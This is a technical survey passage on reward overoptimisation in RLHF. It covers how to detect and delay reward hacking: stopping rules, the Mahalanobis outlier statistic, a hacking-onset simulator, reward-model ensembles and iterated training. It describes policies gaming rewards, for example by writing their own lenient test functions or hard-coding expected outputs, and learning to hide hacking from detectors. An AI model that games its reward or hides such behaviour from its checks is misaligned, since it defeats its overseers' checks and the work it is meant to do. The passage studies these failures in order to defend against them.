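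The training loss is even less informative. In standard GRPO, the advantages of the responses to each prompt add up to zero, so without any KL penalty, the loss is zero at the start of every update, however good or bad the policy is.

### Human comparisons and benchmarks

Human comparisons are the most independent signal and the most expensive. Telling apart the two checkpoints in the earlier example, which have win rates of 65% and 60% against reference answers, takes about 1,500 comparisons in total. Comparing their responses directly takes fewer. If preferences follow the logistic formula used to train reward models, the better checkpoint should win about 55.3% of the time, and about 350 comparisons are enough to separate that from an even split by two standard errors.

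The team also needs to test only a few checkpoints, because the peak is broad. Suppose it saves checkpoints after 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. If the best number of steps lies between about 35 and 565, one of the four is within a factor of 1.41 of it. Under the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to unpenalised runs, that checkpoint keeps at least 92% of the peak gain. People judging the checkpoints still miss errors they have no time to check, and they may favour the same superficial features that the reward model scores highly.

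Benchmarks with known answers require only computing time. If the policy answers half the questions correctly, the score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions and 5 points with 100. Using the same questions for every checkpoint removes some of this noise when comparing checkpoints, because questions that are hard for one checkpoint tend to be hard for the others.

A benchmark measures only what its questions cover, so a mathematics score can hold steady while the policy's answers to ordinary requests become longer and emptier. Scores on different benchmarks also peak at different times, as they did for IFEval and GSM8K in Ivison and colleagues' three-epoch run, so a team should decide before the run which benchmark matters most.

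### Model judges and second reward models

A language model can compare responses much as people do, at a small fraction of the cost. Comparing responses to 500 prompts at each of 20 checkpoints takes 20,000 judgements if the model judges each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response shown first. The sampling noise at each checkpoint is the same as for 500 human comparisons. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *InfoRM* that the wording of the judge's instructions affected the win rates GPT-4 gave, so a team should keep the instructions fixed throughout a run.

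Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to look for reward hacking directly. It marked a response as hacked if the response was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution or strayed far from the question. These criteria catch only familiar failures, so a long, confident answer that gave the wrong time for boiling an egg would not be marked. A judge also gives little protection if it shares the reward model's biases.

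A second reward model, trained on separate data, can score thousands of responses quickly, so its average score contains almost no random noise. The main drawback is that it uses up preference data. Splitting one dataset in half, as Bai and colleagues did, weakens the proxy and leaves both models with any flaw common to the whole dataset. The second model would be more useful if its data came from different annotators, or included difficult cases and responses that someone had lengthened without improving.

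A good reason to stop is that the second model's score has stopped rising. A gap between the two models' scores is not enough by itself, because random error in the proxy will make the second score lag behind even while responses are improving.

### KL distance and internal statistics

KL distance takes almost no computation, but it measures how far the policy has moved from the initial model rather than how good its responses are. The best stopping distance can differ greatly between reward models, so a threshold is most useful when a team has already measured where quality peaks with the same reward model and similar training settings. Average response length is just as easy to compute, but it helps detect only one flaw, excessive length.

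*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes a more elaborate statistic, which counts how many of the policy's responses look unusual in a reward model's internal representation. It requires a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each prompt and response into a short list of 128 or 256 numbers before computing a score. Training encourages the model to keep information that predicts people's preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else.

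To compute the statistic, a team first passes responses from the initial policy through InfoRM and records the average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their lists. It then generates responses from the current policy. For a response with list $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This distance accounts for how much the initial responses vary in each direction. For example, a shift of 5 is unremarkable in a direction where their standard deviation is 10, but extreme where it is 1.

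If the lists of numbers for the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that the initial policy would produce a distance at least as large as the one measured. The method flags a response if this probability is below a chosen level, such as 1%. With 128 numbers, $D^2$ averages 128 for the initial policy, and the 1% cut-off is about 168. The share of flagged responses is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). With the 1% cut-off, it should start at about 1% and rise as the policy's responses become less like the initial ones.

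In training runs against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early on and then rose sharply. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 marked as hacked had much larger distances in InfoRM's internal representation than the others did. The pattern did not appear in the standard reward model's representation, where outliers were often responses that weren't hacked. A team would therefore need to train InfoRM as a monitor even if it used a standard reward model to train the policy.

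The researchers tested MOP as a stopping signal on Llama2-7B. A policy trained against the standard reward model and stopped according to MOP had a substantially higher GPT-4 win rate over the initial policy than one trained to the end. It also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. However, the test covered only AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data, not the harmlessness prompts, where the KL penalty helped most in the main experiments. On those prompts, InfoRM's policy beat the unpenalised standard policy 63.6% of the time and lost 7.6%, but against the standard policy trained with a KL penalty it won 34.9% and lost 28.4%.

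The description of the stopping test doesn't give the MOP value at which the run ended. A team that waited for most responses to become outliers would stop far too late. In the egg example, only 3.6% of answers are long and wrong when the true reward peaks, so even if the method flagged all of them, MOP would have risen only from 1% to about 4.6%, or from 5 to 23 flagged responses in a sample of 500. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of the detector, based on clusters of responses, lagged behind overoptimisation.

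MOP can't distinguish a new kind of flaw from a real improvement that the initial policy rarely produced, because either can make a response unusual. It can also miss a hacked response whose InfoRM representation is ordinary.

### Stopping after two declines

Evaluation scores fluctuate, so a team needs a rule for deciding whether a drop is real. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after two consecutive declines and keeping the checkpoint with the best score. If five evaluations give 61, 64, 66, 65 and 63, the run ends after the fifth and the team keeps the third checkpoint. The rule is designed for computing platforms shared by many customers, where ending one run frees processors for another.

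The researchers tested the method in a simulation and trained no language models. Each trial had 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs and the rest other kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers set the shapes of the score curves in advance, so that 60% of the RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the other 40% kept improving. The simulator evaluated each RLHF run after every 15% of its length and added random noise to the scores.

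| Stopping rule | Stopped jobs that were declining (precision) | Declining jobs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed fraction (50% or 65%) of every RLHF run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss-based rule did badly because the simulated loss levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of run. The last column understates how badly the fixed rule did. The healthy jobs counted there evidently include other kinds of fine-tuning, which the fixed rule never stops, so the rule stopped every healthy RLHF run. If the two-decline rule also left those other jobs alone, it stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs.

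The two-decline rule saved 9.9% of the planned computing time. It couldn't save much more because it has to wait for a second decline. If a run peaks 65% of the way through, the second decline can't appear before the evaluation at 90%, unless noise causes it. Evaluating after every 5% of the run raised the saving to 24.1%, while evaluating after every 30% reduced it to 0.7%. A team could also let every run finish and keep the checkpoint with the best score, so the rule saves computing time but doesn't improve quality.

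More noise made the rule less reliable. The simulated scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after their peak. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule's precision was 91.3%. At 0.12, precision was 81.1% and the rule missed about 30% of the declining runs.

Real runs are likely to cause more false alarms because, unlike the simulated healthy runs, they often level off. If quality is constant and the noise is independent, three successive scores fall twice in a row one time in six. Over ten evaluations, the chance of this happening at least once is 77%. Stopping on a permanent plateau does no harm, but slow improvement can look much the same. If quality rises by one point between evaluations and each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, any three successive scores still have about a 7% chance of falling twice in a row. Saving the full training state lets the team resume after a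 false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is applying the rule to records of real training runs. Their results show that two declines are a good sign of overoptimisation when the curves have the assumed shape, but they don't show how often real curves have that shape.

### Predicting reward hacking before a run

All of these signals require the team to train close to the peak or past it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead aims to predict, before a run begins, when reward hacking will take over. Its data come from 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6B and 4B parameters learned to solve programming problems through GRPO. The runs cover 33 combinations of training settings and produced more than 19.3 million responses over about 9,000 GPU-hours.

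The two training environments had deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt named `run_tests()` as the function that would check the solution but didn't include its code, so a policy could earn the reward by writing its own lenient version. In the other, the policy could write code that returned the right outputs only for the examples in the prompt. An automatic detector labelled each response as correct, hacking or other. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack.

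For each prompt, SimHack tracks a probability for each of the three labels rather than simulating the policy's weights. At every simulated step, it draws labels for a batch of responses, then adjusts the probabilities according to patterns learned from real runs. Adjusting one prompt's probabilities also changes those of other prompts, because a policy that learns a trick on one problem often uses it on others.

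The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to predict the onset for the 4B model under eight combinations of settings. For each combination, they compared the predicted median onset with the median onset in real runs. The average error was 11.3%. One combination had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold, in which case the final step counts as the onset. Without that combination, the average error is 12.9%.

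Estimating the median onset from five real runs with the same settings gave a larger error, 23.5%, because onset varies so much between repeated runs. Collecting the ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the 4B model, so the simulator uses less compute than real runs once a team wants to compare three or more candidates.

A policy that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Two training choices tended to bring it forward:

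- **More responses per prompt.** Suppose one response in 1,000 hacks. A step with 16 prompts and 16 responses to each has a 23% chance of including at least one hack for GRPO to reinforce. With 64 responses to each prompt, the chance is 64%. But those steps also use four times as many responses, so an earlier onset in steps may not mean an earlier onset per response.
- **Easy problems first.** This order leaves the hard problems until late in training. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions are then too rare to compete with hacks.

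They also used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders. In real runs with these orders, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Accuracy before the onset, counting only correct solutions without hacking, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Changing the prompt order can therefore make a longer run possible with the same reward.

The predicted onset is an upper limit for the length of a run, not a good stopping point. In the egg example, the share of long, wrong answers doesn't reach half until $t\approx6$, when the true reward has already fallen to about zero. SimHack also relies on a detector for known loopholes. A team using a learned reward model usually doesn't know in advance which flaws the policy will exploit, so it can't label the examples that the simulator needs.

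### The cost of choosing the best checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest evaluation score is itself a form of optimisation, and it favours checkpoints whose scores are too high by chance. But the pressure is weak. Suppose a team draws $m$ checkpoints from some distribution $p$ and keeps one. The chance $q(c)$ of keeping checkpoint $c$ can't exceed the chance that $c$ is among the $m$ candidates, which is at most $m\,p(c)$. Therefore

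$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}\right]\leq\log m.$$

Choosing among 20 checkpoints conveys at most $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, of information about their scores. For 400 checkpoints the limit is only about 6 nats. These limits hold even though successive checkpoints from one run aren't independent draws. They concern the choice of checkpoint, so they aren't directly comparable with the KL distance between two policies' responses.

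Suppose a team picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints, whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The highest score will be about 4.1 points too high on average. The team loses nothing by choosing that checkpoint, but reporting its score would overstate the policy's quality. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions gives a score without this bias.

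The count has to include every candidate the team compared using the same evaluation. If the team tries 50 runs with 20 checkpoints each, it is choosing among 1,000 candidates, and the limit is 6.9 nats. A team that keeps changing its settings until the stopping signal looks good can therefore weaken the signal, even though no run trains on it.

### Keeping the signal out of the reward

A second reward model's score is harder to exploit as a stopping signal than as part of the training reward. If a team added the score to the reward, policy gradient would reinforce any response that exploited the second model's flaws, over hundreds of thousands of samples. If the team uses the score only to choose which checkpoint to keep, the score doesn't reinforce any responses, so the policy will exploit those flaws only by accident or where the proxy has them too. Deng and colleagues raise a similar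 concern about detectors of reward hacking. Citing Baker and colleagues, they warn that if the detector's verdict is part of the reward, the policy may learn to hide the hacking.

A stopping signal can end training but can't steer it. Suppose that, in the egg example, a second reward model scores all three answers correctly. Using it to choose the stopping point gives a true reward of about 0.84. If the team instead trained on the average of the two models' scores, the correct answer would score 1 and the long, wrong one 0.5. The policy would converge on the correct answer, and the true reward would approach 1. Training on both scores is therefore better when the second corrects the proxy's flaws without introducing serious ones of its own, but the team then needs another signal to decide when to stop.

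*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses Mahalanobis distance both to stop runs and to penalise the reward in proportion to each response's distance. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the penalised Llama2-7B policy in 39.2% of comparisons and the policy trained with InfoRM alone in 16.3%, with the rest tied. The paper also cites the low MOP of the penalised runs as evidence that they avoided reward hacking, but this evidence is weak because the penalty lowers the distances from which MOP is computed.

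## How does a better reward model change the best stopping point?

A better reward model usually moves the peak in true reward further from the initial policy and makes it higher, so the policy can train for longer. In experiments with gold reward models, a larger reward model, more preference data or better training on the same data could produce this effect. It is hard to predict how far the peak will move, so a team that changes its reward model has to look for the stopping point again.

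### Larger reward models

When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all the gold-reward curves. The other constant, $\beta$, which bends the curve down, fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters doubled. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger proxies generalise better to responses unlike their training data.

Even a modest fall in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. With $\alpha=1$, the values below are illustrative, not measured:

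| $\beta$ | Best KL distance (nats) | Best number of steps, relative to $\beta=0.4$ | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Switching from the second reward model to the third raises the gain from 1.8 to 2.5 if the stopping point stays the same, and to 3.1 if training runs for 2.3 times as many steps. About half of the improvement therefore comes without training longer. A team that switches to a weaker model should shorten its runs, since stopping too late reduces the gain more than stopping too early.

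The number of steps may have to rise even more than the table suggests, because a policy can change more slowly when trained against a larger reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps against most of their proxies but extended the runs to 6,000 steps for the largest (1.3B parameters) because the policy was improving more slowly.

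The trend can't continue indefinitely. If $\beta$ fell to 0.2, the formula would put the peak at about 3,000 nats, with an average gain of 11 standard deviations. If gold scores were normally distributed, the initial policy would produce a response that good less than once in $10^{26}$ attempts. A team can use the formula to predict that the peak will come later with a larger reward model, but not to decide how long to train when that means going far beyond the runs it has measured.

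### More comparisons

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more preference data also improved the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger models generally improved faster once past it, but they did not need much less data to reach it. That last result contradicted some of the team's other findings, so it may be specific to the set-up.

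A small dataset also means few training steps, so the team checked whether the models needed longer training. They compared three ways of training a reward model and averaged the results over several sizes. A model that guesses has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four epochs | 0.684 |
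| 8,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.655 |

Training the reward models for four epochs on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, but training them on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, because the additional comparisons supplied information that repeating the same examples could not.

These results suggest using validation loss, measured on held-out comparisons, as a quick test of a new reward model. Gao and colleagues proposed that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their sizes and amounts of data. Tests with best-of-n at $n=1{,}000$ weakly supported this. If this holds, a clear fall in validation loss is a reason to try a longer run.

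Small differences in validation loss are much less informative about the best stopping point. Coste and colleagues trained five 44M reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under best-of-n, the model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were. Retraining a reward model on the same data can therefore move the best stopping point, even if validation loss hardly changes.

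### A KL budget for a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve. In their simplified model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt with probability $p$. When $p$ is larger, prompts share more candidates, so a comparison collected for one prompt is more likely to help with another.

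With $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term in the minimum adds a limit set by the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are candidates for the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the remaining responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among the $2pM$ candidates. The highest of $N$ independent normal values exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, and setting $N = 2pM$ gives the data term apart from the added 1.

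Once $K$ reaches $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the initial policy can't raise the limit on the gain. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p=0.01$, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises the budget from about 7.6 to 9.9 nats. The limit on the gain rises by only 14%, from $3.9\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$.

The KL distance for best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the same budgets of 7.6 and 9.9 nats correspond to about 5,400 and 54,000 candidates per prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify sampling about ten times as many candidates.

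The theory is better at predicting how the budget grows than how large it should be. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can achieve a gain proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. With $p=0.01$ again, this expression stops rising with $K$ at only 1.5 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 2.6 nats for 1,000,000. Both results give logarithmic growth, but they leave a wide range of possible budgets. A team would also have to guess $p$, a simplification that it can't measure in a dataset.

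To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had their 70B gold model choose the better response in 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They fitted several formulas to these peaks, each with two free constants. For the 0.6B proxy, the formulas explained the following shares of the variation:

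| Peak gain grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The results clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth but barely distinguish the first two formulas. When the labels had no noise, the predicted form had a statistically significant advantage over $\log M$ for the 1.7B and 4B proxies. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, the predicted form explained around 95% of the variation, and $\log M$ did slightly better for the 0.6B proxy.

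The experiments measured how high the peak was, not the KL distance at which it occurred, so they support the predicted effect of data on the attainable reward but don't directly test the rule for setting $K$. They also increased the amount of data by adding prompts. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

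The experiments must also involve a different mechanism from the one in the theory. If rewards were independent, comparing separate pairs would show only which response in each pair was better, and the average gain could never exceed $0.56\sigma$, however many pairs there were. Reward models can exceed this limit because they learn features that many good responses share. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence that the formula describes the results than that the theory explains them.

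None of these budgets is a suitable KL threshold for PPO. Aouad and colleagues left policy training to future work, and Gao and colleagues report that policy gradient uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n chooses among the initial policy's responses, so its distance grows only with the logarithm of $n$, whereas each PPO step starts from an already changed policy. Even with 60,000 candidates, best-of-n reaches about 10 nats, while Stiennon and colleagues' main summarisation policies were at 14 and 18 nats. A PPO run that stopped at 7.6 nats could give up much of the available improvement.

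Plotting gold reward against proxy reward makes PPO and best-of-n look more alike. PPO initially needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward then peaks higher. Training the reward model on more data should still allow a longer PPO run, but a team has to measure how much longer.

### Training the reward model on rarely compared responses

Stopping the reward model's training early can also change how long it is best to train the policy. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces both the reward model's overfitting and the policy's overoptimisation to responses that appear in very few comparisons.

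In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C both have a reward of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with A. If C wins, the training loss keeps falling as the reward model raises C's score further above A's, without limit. A policy that optimises this score for long enough will always choose C. The thousand comparisons between A and B can't prevent this, because they contain no information about C.

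One pass over the data works better because it gives rare comparisons little influence. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, a single gradient step changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. Even if C beats A, the expected differences are about 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B. The reward model then correctly ranks A first, which avoids the worst error, but its scores are still inaccurate because it places C far above B although they are equally good.

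Iterative data smoothing aims to allow longer training without this problem. It starts with ordinary labels, where 1 means that the first response won and 0 that it lost. After each epoch, it replaces the label $y$ with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's current prediction:

$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,y+w\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(a')\big).$$

Here $r(a)$ and $r(a')$ are the scores of the two responses, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ sets how quickly the labels change. The reward model learns the real preference for a common pair before the labels have moved much. For a rare pair, the model's prediction stays near one half and the label moves towards that value, so a single surprising result gradually loses influence on training.

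Zhu and colleagues tested smoothing on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 6B model as the gold standard and proxy reward models of 125M, 1B and 3B parameters. The proxies began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing their loss on held-out comparisons kept falling until it levelled off. They then trained a 125M policy with PPO against the best checkpoint of each proxy. The gold reward fell within a few thousand steps against the ordinary proxies but kept rising against the smoothed ones. Smoothing therefore moved the peak in gold reward beyond the end of the run, without more data or a larger reward model.

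Smoothing does not remove the need to stop training the reward model. In the simplified equations that Zhu and colleagues use to analyse the method, the labels and the model stop changing only when every label is one half, at which point the reward model has no preferences. Their accuracy guarantee covers only runs short enough that the labels have barely changed. In their language-model experiments, the labels moved 70% of the way to the model's prediction after each epoch, far more than the guarantee allows, and they still used held-out comparisons to select the checkpoint. Smoothing also addresses only random variation in the data. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, comparisons that show this preference are common, and the reward model will learn the bias accurately.

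### Several reward models at once

Combining several reward models into an ensemble can also make the reward less exploitable. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which affected the output layer's initial weights and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

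In the example about boiling an egg, suppose all five models give the correct answer a 1. Four give the long, wrong answer a 2, but the fifth gives it −1. The wrong answer's average is 1.4, so training on the average would still favour it. Its worst-case score is −1, and subtracting half the variance from its average gives about 0.7. Both are below the correct answer's score of 1, so either method would favour the correct answer.

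Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4B policy with PPO and used a 7B gold model. To imitate disagreement between annotators, they trained the proxies on data with 25% of the labels wrong. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With a penalty of 0.01, both prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this penalty substantially lowered performance.

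The ensemble remained useful as the reward models grew. With both 44M and 1.3B proxies, the uncertainty-weighted policy's responses had higher gold scores than those of policies trained on single reward models on an average of 63% of prompts. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members, and a fifth made little difference.

Coste and colleagues also extended runs with the 44M proxies to 10,000 steps. The ensemble policies stayed close to their best gold reward, and they concluded that ensembling "removes the need for early stopping". That conclusion is too broad, because the runs used a KL penalty as well as an ensemble and tested only one size of proxy against one gold model. Members of an ensemble can also share a flaw, especially when they start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data. If all five gave the long, wrong answer a 2, the average and the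 lowest score would both be 2, the variance would be zero, and the policy would overoptimise as before.

### Replacing the reward model during training

Repeatedly training new reward models on fresh comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, is called iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict its effect, but did not test the prediction. They assumed that the policy continues from one round to the next, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, and that distances $d$, the square roots of the KL distances, add up. If $k$ rounds cover an equal share of a total distance $d$, the gain is

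$$R_k(d)=k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of replacing the reward model. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, splitting a run to 20 nats into four rounds raises the predicted gain from 1.8 to 4.3. Under the same assumptions, the best total distance becomes $k$ times as long, because the policy could move as far with each new reward model as it could in a single run. Four full-length rounds would therefore give four times the gain of one.

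This prediction must fail when there are many rounds, because each round then covers a short distance, where the formula overestimates the gain. In the 20-nat example, 13 rounds would give a larger gain than any policy at that distance could achieve in the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues with $\sigma=1$. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

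*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports smaller benefits in simulations. The simulations ran for four rounds with a 410M policy, proxies of 70M or 160M parameters and a 7B gold model. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps. The gold reward improved from round to round, but for most methods the gains tapered off after the third. Every method still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

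The most reliable approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the supervised model. Because of the restart, distances don't add up across rounds as they do in the formula. Later rounds do better because the new reward model is more accurate, so the policy can safely move further from the supervised model in a single run. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances.

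Pooling the data also helps explain why the gains shrink. The second round doubles the number of comparisons, but the fourth increases it by only a third. If the attainable reward grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, each round should add less than the one before. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also brought smaller gains in later rounds.

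Continuing from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, worked badly. Wolf and colleagues found that after overoptimising in the first two rounds, these policies averaged a gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had become less varied, so policy gradient had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new weights gave steadier improvement, particularly with the larger reward model, but the most overoptimised runs did not recover.

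These failures are not a fair test of Gao and colleagues' prediction for rounds that end at their peaks. Wolf and colleagues gave every round the same number of steps and used a KL penalty of only 0.0001, so many policies were already damaged when the next round began. Stopping late matters less if the policy restarts each round, and the bad responses may even help, because new comparisons can teach the next reward model to score them lower. If the policy carries over, the team should stop each round before the decline, since a new reward model may not repair the damage.

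## Which reward model is best when the run will be short?

For a short run, the best reward model is the one that raises true reward fastest, and a more accurate model can be slower. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to give. If those scores are nearly equal, policy gradient improves the policy slowly, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. With enough training, the more accurate model can still produce the higher true reward, so the choice of reward model depends on when the team plans to stop.

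### A perfect ranking with almost no variance

For a prompt $x$ and policy $\pi$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The variance of a reward model's scores is half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. It therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

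Suppose the initial policy gives each of four responses with a probability of 25%, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Third | −0.3 | 0.51 | −0.8 |
| Worst | −1.0 | 0.50 | −0.3 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.000125. Model B gets two of the six pairs wrong and has a variance of 0.395, about 3,000 times as large.

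### Why low variance slows training

The effect is easiest to see in a policy with a separate parameter for each response. The softmax function turns these parameters, called logits, into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$, where $V$ is the policy's average score. The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore

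$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-V)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)^2=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

The proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so this rate can never exceed the variance of the scores. When the scores are close together, the objective is nearly flat around the policy.

A flat start doesn't prove that a run will be slow, because the slope could steepen quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, since low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. Their first theorem covers any language model that generates tokens one at a time through a softmax. It assumes exact gradients and a vanishingly small learning rate. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time needed to raise the average of any chosen reward, true or proxy, by an amount $\gamma$. Then

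$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $S$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_0$ the initial policy. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the model's outputs react to changes in its weights. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time. For policies with a separate parameter per response, the exponent is $-1/2$, so a fourfold drop is enough to double it.

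The theorem gives only a minimum time. High variance makes fast training possible but doesn't guarantee it, and any quick rise may be in the proxy reward alone. The minimum is also very loose, because the denominator of $C$ contains eight times the square of the maximum length, which is about 2.1 million for responses of 512 tokens. A team can use the theorem to understand why training with a reward model is slow, but not to calculate how many epochs training needs.

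### Why accuracy doesn't determine speed

Two further theorems assume a separate parameter for each response as well as exact gradients. According to the second, for any initial policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The accurate model gives all responses nearly the same score. The inaccurate one gives a single good response the highest score and can rank everything else backwards. With 1,000 possible responses, it could rank just 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with the inaccurate model takes time at most proportional to one over the initial probability of the good response, so it is guaranteed to be quick only if the policy already gives that response fairly often.

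This doesn't make accuracy a disadvantage. The general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, and at each level some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the initial policy. Suppose responses A and B are equally good. One reward model gives A a high score and everything else the minimum, and a second does the same for B. A policy that often generates A will learn quickly from the first model but very slowly from the second, which gives almost everything the policy generates the same score. For a policy that often generates B, the second model is better. This holds even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

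### The main experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia policy with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, stood in for the true reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in the share of prompts, from none to all, for which the compared responses came from the initial policy rather than UltraFeedback. They made a sixth proxy by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but removes nearly all the variance on those prompts.

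| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
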